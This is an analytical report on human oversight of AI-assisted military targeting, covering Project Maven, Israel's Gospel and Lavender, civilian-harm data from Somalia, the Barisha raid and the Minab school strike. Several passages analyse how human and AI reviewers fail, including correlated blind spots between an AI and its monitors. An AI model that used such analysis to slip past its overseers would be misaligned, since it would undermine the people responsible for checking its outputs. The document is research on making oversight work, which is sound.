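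If reviewers of target lists behave the same way, a test in which half the recommendations are wrong will overstate the share of errors they catch in the field. As with a more reliable aid, the list with fewer errors would still be safer. At those miss rates, reviewers would miss 3 errors on a list with 10 errors and 35 on a list with 500.

### Twenty minutes or twenty seconds

Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in a day. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 333 staff-hours, which would require about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish the list in 5.6 hours. The Conversation reported that a source told +972 Magazine of spending about 20 seconds per target in Gaza, although the Israeli army says its analysts must examine targets independently.

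In 20 seconds, a reviewer can see whether the label fits the picture, whether the coordinates fall in the right district, and any warning the software shows. The reviewer can't open the database entry for the warehouse in that time, or ask who wrote it and when. Twenty minutes is enough time to do both and to complete the operator's other checks in target development, but it may not be enough to learn who sleeps in the building next door, which can take days of observation.

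Forty-two reviewers is a small number for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day, but adding them would more than triple the 20-person targeting cell in the XVIII Airborne Corps exercise. Planners who prepare targets before a war can spread the 333 hours of review over months, but someone then has to check for changes just before the strike. Dorsey warns that when software produces very long lists, staff under time pressure may skip verification altogether.

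In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses.

A headquarters could do the same by spending 20 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful targets and 20 seconds on each of the other 900. This would take 38 hours, instead of the 333 needed to spend 20 minutes on every target. It works only if somebody can tell beforehand which targets are doubtful. The system's own confidence score is a poor indicator, because a recommendation based on an old record can still get a high score. The age of the record, the lack of a recent picture and the presence of homes nearby are probably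 better indicators.

### Errors in the reviewer's own sources

More time does not help if the reviewer spends it rereading the record that caused the software's error. Suppose a list has N targets and a share p of them is wrong. Suppose a share s of these errors also appears in the reviewer's own sources, so the reviewer cannot detect them, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors that the available evidence can reveal.

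The list then contains N·p errors. A share 1 − s of them is detectable, and the reviewer catches a share c of those, so the number that pass is:

N·p·(1 − c(1 − s))

If 5 percent of the targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong, the list has 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of detectable errors lets 10 pass if the reviewer's sources share none of the errors. If the sources share half of them, the reviewer can detect only 25, catches 20 and lets 30 pass. The table gives the average number that pass for other invented values.

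| Catch rate for detectable errors | No errors shared | A quarter shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 28 | 33.5 | 39 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100% | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |

Starting from 30, a perfect reviewer would save only 5 more targets, while halving the share of common errors would save 10. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on food-benefit payments and found the same limit, since even perfect detection of the errors the software could find did not reduce the other kinds. An outdated database record is this kind of error. Sgourdou (2026) cites CNN reporting that American personnel ignored warnings about old data before the Minab strike.

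A second reviewer catches few additional errors if both reviewers use the same database. Of the 30 errors that passed the first reviewer, 25 come from mistakes in the database and 5 are oversights. The second reviewer catches 4 of the oversights, so 26 errors pass. A third would reduce the number to just over 25, and adding more reviewers could not reduce it below 25. If the second reviewer has separate sources, such as a new photograph and a current map of schools, and catches 80 percent of the 30 errors, 6 pass.

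*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which deals with AI systems that audit each other, gives a general formula for how many independent reviewers a group is worth. For n reviewers, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ runs from 0, if their misses are unrelated, to 1, if they all miss the same things. At ρ = 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no group of any size is worth more than 2.

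A reviewer who works from separate sources can still make the same mistakes as the system, because some cases are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and language models, cites evidence that the breast lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. A well-camouflaged launcher, or a clinic in a former barracks, might cause the same problem in targeting.

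Hospitals' experience with second checks suggests that a second officer's signature is weak evidence that anyone looked at the target afresh. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of the rule that two nurses must verify certain medicines. Nurses skipped the check when they were busy, no colleague was free or the risk seemed low. When they did check, the second nurse often just confirmed what the first had said, and each could assume that the other was being careful. The few rigorous studies disagree about whether double-checking reduces errors.

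### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge condition into whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether they interpret it correctly. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) gives three conditions for targeting: the operator can explain the recommendation, has time to assess it and is free to reject it. Together, these proposals require access to evidence, time, competence, authority and motivation. They are based on argument and on research in other fields, and nobody seems to have tested them together in a targeting cell. The formula still shows what each could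 contribute.

Access to evidence matters most when many errors are shared, because only new evidence can reduce s. Even a skilled, careful analyst cannot discover that the database is wrong by looking only at Maven's summary of it, but can do so by requesting a new satellite picture or calling someone who knows the town.

Time and competence mainly raise c. A reviewer needs to know what a missile depot looks like and which mistakes the software tends to make, and needs enough time to look for them. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning and, in extreme cases, even to press the button that stops the system. Extra time reduces s only if the reviewer uses it to consult another source.

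The formula counts an error as caught only if the target comes off the list, so a reviewer's authority matters as much as their ability to notice errors. If a reviewer notices 80 percent of the detectable errors but superiors overrule half the objections, the effective catch rate is 40 percent. If half the errors are shared, 40 of the 50 wrong targets stay on the list. Sterz and colleagues also point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output stand if they cannot explain their doubt well. Requiring written reasons only for refusals would therefore push officers towards approval.

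Powerlessness may also affect how people see their job. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with drone overseers, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than participants who did.

Motivation depends a good deal on what the organisation rewards. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that favour quick acceptance of AI outputs, and Sterz and colleagues describe the conflict of a manager who must hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. An officer who has to fill a target list by evening and also verify it faces a similar conflict. If that officer stops checking the list properly, c falls towards zero and the other conditions make no difference.

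Closer review also leads reviewers to reject some correct targets, which the formula leaves out. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a simulation of cyber defence in which increasing review from about an eighth of the alerts to all of them cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6 to 0.7 percent, but also cut detection of real attacks from 97.1 to 88.5 percent. Some loss was built in, because the simulation assumed that analysts recognise 90 percent of real attacks, but the trade-off also exists in practice. A force can usually wait another day to strike a correctly identified warehouse, but it has less time if the target is a launcher about to fire.

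### Do explanations help or persuade?

Developers often try to support reviewers by having the software explain its recommendations. A good explanation helps the reviewer decide what to check. If the software identifies a site as a depot because of a 2016 database entry and six lorries in the yard, the reviewer can check what has happened there since 2016. But an explanation can also make a recommendation more convincing without making it more likely to be right. Gaube and colleagues cite a series of studies in which explanations did not reliably produce understanding or better interventions.

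Research on visual cues points to the same risk. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), a paper on headsets that point out targets to the wearer, reports some evidence that a more realistic arrow helps people more when it is right and misleads them more when it is wrong. Fluent text from a language model may well have a similar effect.

An explanation drawn from the same database cannot reduce s unless it includes a detail, such as a date, that prompts the reviewer to look elsewhere. It could raise or lower c, and armed forces could measure its effect by giving reviewers a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each they accept. If explanations raise acceptance of both kinds equally, they are persuading reviewers without helping them tell right from wrong. The Small Wars Journal test, in which the operator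 must say why the system chose a target, would not detect this, because an operator can pass it by repeating the software's explanation. Asking operators what evidence would show that the recommendation is wrong, and whether they have looked for it, would reveal more.

Reviewers may also catch more errors if they examine the evidence before seeing the system's output. Sterz and colleagues describe how that output anchors people, who then notice the facts that agree with it and overlook others. Dorsey applies this to civilian harm, arguing that a commander who sees the software's casualty estimate first may stay close to it even when new information suggests a different number. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, concludes that a person's independence from a machine declines with exposure and that organisations have to protect it deliberately. It cites research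 in which people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own judgement first. For targeting, this would mean showing the analyst the unmarked image before adding the system's yellow box. People tend to like such systems less, and the method won't work at 20 seconds per target, but a headquarters could use it for the most doubtful cases.

### When the software checks the person

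Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people also make mistakes, which software can catch. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person and several AI agents ran experiments together and corrected one another. When the person said the team had not yet collected any data, the lead agent corrected this from the files on disk. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person was often the one to spot results that made no scientific sense.

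Targeting could use a similar division of work. A program can compare the dates of 1,000 database entries with the latest pictures in minutes. US Central Command has moved in this direction since Minab by expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

The formula also applies to a machine reviewer, so a second AI model that reads the same database will confirm the same outdated entry. Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. There is still some benefit, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. A simple fixed rule, such as holding any target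 without a picture from the past month, shares none of a language model's blind spots, but it catches only the kind of error its designers anticipated.

A headquarters also has to decide what happens when the officer's judgment conflicts with the program's output. If the officer can dismiss the program's warning with a click, the danger is algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. If either a warning from the program or a doubt from the officer can hold a target until somebody finds new evidence, the headquarters will approve fewer wrong targets but delay more correct ones.

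## What is known from Gaza, Somalia and US units about these systems in use?

No armed force has published how many of its software's recommendations were wrong, or how many of those an officer stopped. Public knowledge of these systems in use comes from US exercises, Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, groups that count civilian deaths, and Katrina Manson's interviews for *Project Maven*.

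### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps worked out how to use Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In an early test in the summer of 2020, a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

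The comparison with 2003 comes from these exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023. It reports that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history.

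"Matched" here refers to efficiency, the measure by which General Erik Kurilla, then the corps's commander, also judged the project. Probasco doesn't give the number of targets, the time per target or the share of targets that were right, and explains that details of a system in operational use are unsuitable for publication. The exercises finished with live fire at practice targets, with no civilians present. It is also hard to say who is included in the 20, because at least 21 companies helped to build the system and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers, teaching them to use it and noting what frustrated the soldiers.

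Later accounts credit Maven with more than earlier ones did. In 2024 Probasco described 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed, as a goal Army leaders hoped to reach. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a year later Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven could already do this. Whitworth has also said that the 20 people outperformed the older cell. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures of about 1,000 targets a day before Maven included language models and 5,000 a day with them. A rate of 1,000 an hour would be 24,000 a day, so these numbers must count different things, perhaps quick decisions in one case and finished target files in the other.

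Wikipedia's *Project Maven* repeats a more modest estimate from a senior targeting officer of 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Some of the time saved must come from no longer having to search several systems, but some may come from spending less time thinking. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that another officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

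Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that in 2023 and 2024 the developers of the Maven Smart System counted six points in a decision cycle at which a person acted. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

There is some evidence that soldiers in the corps kept using their own judgement. They told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse when the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, operators switched algorithms off because they were becoming less accurate. This is about the best example of calibrated trust from any unit that uses these systems, but it is an anecdote, and the unit was unusual. Its soldiers had helped to develop the software, knew what its output should look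 like, and could easily contact engineers. Most of Maven's users have joined since then, and nobody has reported how often they switch algorithms off.

The Iran war has produced much larger numbers, which also count targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Other former officials thought the software had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. These are informed opinions, but nobody has published the error rates needed to test them.

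### How often Maven has been right

The published accuracy figures are old or undated, and most trace back to Manson's reporting. After the first detection programs reached Somalia in December 2017, more than half of their detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first generation of models was less than 30 percent accurate, and at times less than 10 percent. In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. In March 2026, Airwars still put accuracy below 30 percent in deserts like those of western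 Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. If a program marks 100 objects and only 45 are vehicles, more than half of its detections are wrong, but it may still have found every vehicle in the area. A program that marks only 10 objects, all of them vehicles, makes no false detections but may have missed another 50 vehicles. Without further explanation, "30 percent accuracy" could describe either kind of failure. An operator would have to check each mark in the first case and search the unmarked parts of the picture in the second.

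All of the figures measure object recognition, not how often a building or person on a target list was a lawful target. They would also be a poor guide to the software of 2026, which has had years of further training. The drop in performance in unfamiliar surroundings is more likely to have persisted, so when a unit moves to another country, its software needs a new test, whatever it scored before.

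### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known systems produce different kinds of target. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that an enemy may be using and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender lists men it links to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Israel has not published how either system works, so most of what follows comes from officials' remarks and anonymous testimony.

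Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the war of May 2021, the division using the Gospel software produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. But that division employs hundreds of people, and only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel, so the software cannot have caused the whole increase.

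A report on that war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank in Washington, found that the Gospel's data had examples of targets but lacked examples of things that were not targets. Analysts had thrown away the intelligence on sites they had examined and ruled out. A program with few such examples has little basis for telling a harmless building from a military one. The discarded files also showed which sites analysts had rejected, and an outsider would need that record to judge how well they were reviewing targets.

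The account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call in 2024. They said that Lavender had at one point listed up to 37,000 men. The army approved its wide use after checking a sample of the names and finding about 90 percent correct. One officer quoted by Airwars reported spending 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", handling dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human". According to +972, reviewers mainly confirmed in that time that the target was a man. This would reveal whether a man's phone had passed to his wife, but not whether a man on the list had never been a fighter.

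The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Its account of the software is closer to the six officers' account than it sounds, because a database that combines many sources can also produce names of possible targets. The main disagreement is over what the analysts did next. The directives do not prove that the independent examinations took place. The officers' testimony is good evidence that some units relied on very brief reviews during part of the war, but it cannot show how every unit worked and is much weaker evidence of how many strikes resulted.

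### A mistake or a policy?

If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on the list by mistake. That estimate depends on what the checkers counted as membership. The 10 percent error rate also covers only the men on the list, so it would not include children or neighbours killed alongside a correctly identified man.

The officer with 20 seconds per name may have approved the list without any automation bias. An officer who knew that nine names in ten were right would have calibrated trust in the system, but would still approve the whole list if commanders had decided that this accuracy was good enough for a strike on a junior militant. One of the sources defended accepting this error rate, saying that an army at war does not want to invest manpower in such a man and so "you're willing to take the margin of error".

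If a wrong target would stay on the list even when every reviewer did exactly what the orders required, the cause is policy, and only the people who set it can change the outcome. Otherwise, the operators made a mistake, and better training could help. By this test, most of Lavender's reported errors seem to come from policy, since confirming that a target is male catches very few of them.

Spending only 20 seconds on each name was also a choice. Spending 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly five and a half weeks for 40 people working eight-hour shifts every day. It would have taken longer in practice, because the analysts had other work and the list kept changing, but it would still have been feasible for an army whose target division already had hundreds of staff.

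Later reporting emphasizes what commanders allowed more than what the software got wrong. Two thresholds mattered. The first was how strong the evidence had to be before a man went on the list, and a source told +972 that the number of names depended on this threshold. The second was how many civilian deaths an officer could accept as the expected result of one strike. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20. The Guardian's sources said that the homes of junior Hamas members had not been targets in earlier campaigns but were in this one, and that the air force often hit them with unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house.

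Under these rules, Lavender would still have led to the deaths of many families even if it had never made a mistake. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* similarly attributes the results to AI combined with existing doctrine. It quotes Yuval Abraham, the +972 journalist who broke the story, as saying that AI let Israel achieve "the effective results of carpet bombing" while keeping the legitimacy of an attack based on data. The software still made a difference, because permission to bomb the homes of junior fighters has little effect without thousands of names and addresses.

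### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven went to Somalia in December 2017, to the Baledogle airbase, which US special forces were using. The software sent there detected people and vehicles in drone video. The platform that staff now use to manage targets came later, and CSIS treats the detection models as only one of the platform's many data feeds. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

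In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) presents the analysis, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The figures in the first three rows here come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is derived from the first two.

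| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

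Maven might have caused the extra strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But The Intercept notes that the rules also changed in 2017, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The declaration loosened a requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Intercept also notes that lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

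The number of later US airstrikes in Somalia also seems to have depended far more on who was president than on the software. Common Dreams cites a count of 63 strikes in 2019, 51 during all four years of Biden's presidency, and 96 in 2025. Strikes became much rarer under Biden even though Maven improved and its use grew greatly.

Analysts may also have made little use of Maven during the first part of the later period. The program analyzed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and it marked nearly everything. Manson told Hendrix that the analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using it. Kraus says they disconnected it altogether until a contractor who understood their work persuaded them to try again. Some of the 153 strikes may therefore have taken place while the software was off, but information about which strikes used it is classified.

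The death counts also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions between 2007 and late 2025, fewer than the 104 that the new analysis finds in four of those years. The analysis may find more because it covers all "alleged" strikes, which is a wider category. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the organisation doing the recording changed in the middle of the later period.

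Official figures are no help. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command in early 2020 acknowledged only two civilian deaths from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade: a woman and a child who died near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018, a few months after Maven arrived. The Intercept (2023) later published the military's investigation, which found that the troops had followed standard procedures. Whether Maven played any part is unknown. Checking whether people followed a procedure cannot reveal that the procedure was bad, and an inquiry into a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each target would have the same limitation.

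The Somali figures are therefore poor evidence that Maven caused additional deaths, and The Intercept considers it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role while the Pentagon keeps its use secret. It also correctly notes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told the journalists that its technology is critical to the "protection of civilians", and a member of the Maven team has argued that AI would have saved the ten civilians killed by a US drone in Kabul in 2021, in a strike that did not involve Maven. Either may be right, but nobody has tested their claims.

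### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maimed their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers on the way home from an olive press.

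The US military maintains that the three were enemy fighters who ignored warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined a redacted copy of the military's report, which gives a timeline. At 11.26 pm, troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound and drove 165 metres along an unlit road, with soldiers about 344 metres ahead. At 11.27, an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react before the attack began. When the men fled the van, the aircraft fired at them again.

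NPR found no evidence in the file that the men were fighters, apart from the troops' judgment on the spot. An analyst had recommended adding any intelligence that supported the claim, but the military has no record that anyone did. The military also never contacted Barakat. A second review was nearly finished in August 2024, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024), but the military has never released the results.

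If Barakat is telling the truth, this was a strike on civilians in which the software made no mistake. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people then decided, within about a minute and in the dark, that it was hostile. Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice would not cover this case, because the detection was correct.

The detection may still have contributed to the deaths. It drew the commander's attention to a van in the middle of a firefight but gave no information about who was inside, and there was very little time to find out. Without it, the van might have driven past unnoticed, or the soldiers might have noticed it only when it was much closer and opened fire themselves. In Somalia, Maven won over sceptical operators when, during a live raid, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom nobody had seen. Such detections can protect soldiers, but they can also endanger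 a passing driver if nobody can establish who has been found before the shooting starts.

### What a record of each strike could show

The public did not learn of Maven's part at Barisha until seven years later, and NPR's detailed account of the official report does not mention AI. This seems to be normal, as Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

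In a more recent case, the US military says it cannot tell whether AI was used. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. The US military later accepted responsibility and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars and The Independent asked about the role of AI. A spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that the military had used it at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

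This is surprising, because advocates of these systems told Manson that the software could improve accountability, since it tags every piece of data and lets investigators follow a decision from start to finish. Whitworth's agency has had a standard label for AI-generated intelligence since 2025. Either the information about al-Rawi's death was lost, or it never reached the investigators, or the command prefers not to discuss it.

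Even if armed forces published their logs, the easiest number to release would be the share of recommendations that officers accept, which would reveal very little on its own. For example, two headquarters might each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. In the first, careful officers accept the 90 right ones and reject the 10 wrong ones. In the second, officers reject 10 at random, so on average they accept 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Both accept 90 percent, so to tell them apart an investigator would have to know whether each recommendation was right, including the rejected ones. Armies rarely investigate targets they decided not to strike.

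Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. These figures would be easier to collect and would show whether a real review was possible, though a slow reviewer with many sources can still be wrong. An even simpler disclosure would be a list of past strikes showing whether Maven contributed to each one. Researchers could then match that list with the incidents Airwars has recorded and compare strikes with and without Maven in the same country and months and under the same rules. The comparison would still be imperfect, because commanders may use the software for harder cases, but it would remove the largest weakness of the Somali analysis.

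## What went wrong before the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Leaks have revealed far more about this strike than about any other in which Maven may have played a part. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but published nothing, so public knowledge of it comes from satellite images, residents of Minab, and officials who spoke anonymously to American news organisations. The images and the deaths are well documented, but accounts of the decisions inside US Central Command come from a handful of unnamed people and are not entirely consistent.

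### A school beside a naval base

The school building used to be part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post and outside experts compared old satellite pictures for a report that also appeared as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. They found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the two had separate entrances by early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

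Public sources showed this before the strike. Reuters found that the school had a colourful website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Human Rights Watch (2026) marked the walls on a commercial satellite picture from 19 February, nine days before the strike. CNN found another from December 2025 in which people seem to be playing in the yard, according to Yuan's (2026) summary for China's state news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

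The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns each one to an agency that must keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that responsibility for the Minab entry probably lay with either the DIA itself or Central Command's intelligence staff. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies and examines the pictures, and The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were looking at its work too. An analyst in any of these three organisations could have prevented the strike years in advance by comparing two pictures and getting the entry corrected. But the database is very large, and an analyst who believed the entry was correct had no particular reason to recheck it.

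### The analyst's note

One analyst did notice the changes at the site and recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official gave the Associated Press much the same account, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, and added that the people who developed the targets never knew the building was a school.

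The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and that Congress's auditors criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

It is unclear what else the analyst could have done. In a July letter, Democratic Senator Kaine (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target after they report them. If a procedure existed and the analyst did not use it, the analyst made a mistake that others might have avoided, but if there was none, the analyst had done about as much as the system allowed.

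Other people then reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. In Kaine's words, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Reviewers who checked it against the same outdated record would have reached the same conclusion each time.

According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the second entrance and the play area were all visible from above. If that figure is right, the reviewers trusted the label even though their picture contradicted it, so a newer picture might not have helped them.

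### The missing civilian-protection staff

The no-strike list should have been a separate safeguard, since it does not depend on the target database being right. Wes Bryant, who ran assessments of civilian harm at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that work on updating the list stopped when Hegseth cut the center, and that it was well known inside the Pentagon that the list was out of date. The Pentagon had set up the center on Congress's instructions in late 2022, seven years after the wall went up, so the gap existed before the cuts, which removed people who were trying to update the list. Had the school been on the list, a comparison of coordinates should have stopped the strike, so either the school was missing from the list or nobody made the comparison.

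Hegseth's orders cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, according to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a strongly partisan newsletter whose source is a September 2026 Bloomberg article on the size of the cuts. By the same account, Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

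Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take ten people a little over four working days and one person 42. A full team might still have missed the school or never reached it, but a single official had almost no chance of finding it without a tip.

### The warnings and the approval

In July CNN reported, citing three people, that the MIDB and MARS databases both marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. In the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards, senior Pentagon officials pressed their subordinates to supply targets quickly. Analysts therefore first updated the "high-level" targets, mobile ones such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many "low-level" targets still had old information when the war began. For some, including the school, it was about ten years old, according to Yuan.

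Senior commanders approved them anyway. Two of the sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

It made sense to check the mobile targets first, because a launcher can move in an hour. But the use of a building can also change. The commanders could have postponed strikes on the old entries until someone had checked them. Waiting would have had a military drawback, since boats and equipment might have left the base once the war had begun, and Minab is close to a strait that both sides wanted to control.

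Checking every target would also have been feasible. Twenty minutes is plenty of time to find a school's website or compare two satellite pictures. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and spending 20 minutes on each would have taken about 1,830 hours, or one 40-hour week for 46 people. The Israeli military has said that Israel and the US spent thousands of hours identifying targets before the war.

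No published account describes a warning that mentioned a school. On the evidence so far, the commanders ignored a notice that the information was old, which is serious but different from ignoring a report of children in the building. A notice that applies to most of a country's targets doesn't show which entries are wrong, and people who see it on file after file soon stop reading it. But the staff had updated some targets and not others, so somebody must have known which ones still needed updating.

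Two more checks could have caught the error. The first was vetting, which current US doctrine makes optional, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again. The second was the review that normally takes place in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when reviewers could have asked for a computer-vision program to compare old and new images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this.

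The approving commander had the clearest power to stop the strike. A three-star officer usually fills this role, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. Nobody has publicly named the person who approved the Minab strike.

### The morning of 28 February

Saturday is a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9.40 am, and the school's staff started calling parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10.15, according to the AP, that schools across the country were closing, but hundreds of pupils were probably still inside the school in Minab.

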